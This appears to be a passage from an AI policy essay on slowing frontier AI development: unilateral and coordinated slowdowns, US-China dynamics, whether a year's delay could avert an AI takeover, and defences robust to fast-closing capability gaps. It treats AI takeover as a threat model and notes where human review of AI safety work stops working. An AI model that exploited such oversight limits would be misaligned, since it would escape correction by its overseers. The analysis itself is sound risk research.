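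Anthropic has since taken small steps on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. On METR's trend, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks. A company would need roughly 9 to 17 six-week delays to gain the year or two Amodei wants.

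A company that slows down alone also risks losing its lead to a less careful one. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic argued this in June, saying that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Fortune (2026) describes the common fear that a pause would help China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. A slowdown would then reduce the American lead less than critics expect, but it would do little to stop Chinese researchers from developing their own methods.

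Even a coordinated slowdown might be too short to prevent an AI takeover. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of computation from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably not enough. They would use the year to negotiate something more lasting. Companies would also keep buying chips during the slowdown, so progress could jump when it ended. If their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold during a one-year limit, capabilities research could restart with 2.6 times the computation it would have had without that growth.

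In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. A slowdown is most valuable if it begins while researchers have specific alignment work to do with current models and ends when they have finished it. A shortage begins and ends for reasons unrelated to that work, so safety plans shouldn't count on one arriving in time.

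### Could the gaps close too quickly to matter?

If AI's weaknesses disappear within months, planning around them may be a waste of effort. For example, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year. A government that began a three-year programme in October 2025 assuming AI couldn't do freelance work would have been proved wrong before the programme was half finished. AI that learned to judge research well could close several other gaps soon afterwards.

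This is a good reason not to rely on any weakness that better training could fix. It applies much less to gaps that depend on the physical world, where faster AI research helps less. So the gap between hacking and physical skill will probably last for years, but the gap between checkable research and good judgement could close by 2028.

A short gap can also do lasting damage. If AI could find flaws in hospital software six months before the hospitals could fix them, criminals would have six months to attack. The hospitals would not have time to develop a response, so they would have to prepare before the gap opened, and a shorter gap would make early preparation even more important.

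Planners are less likely to waste work if they choose defences that are useful whether a gap lasts six months or six years. Examples include replacing obsolete servers, detecting outbreaks early and giving evaluators access to unreleased models. Requiring a person to approve every AI-written safety result is not such a defence, because it works only while people can keep up with the results and judge them better than AI can.
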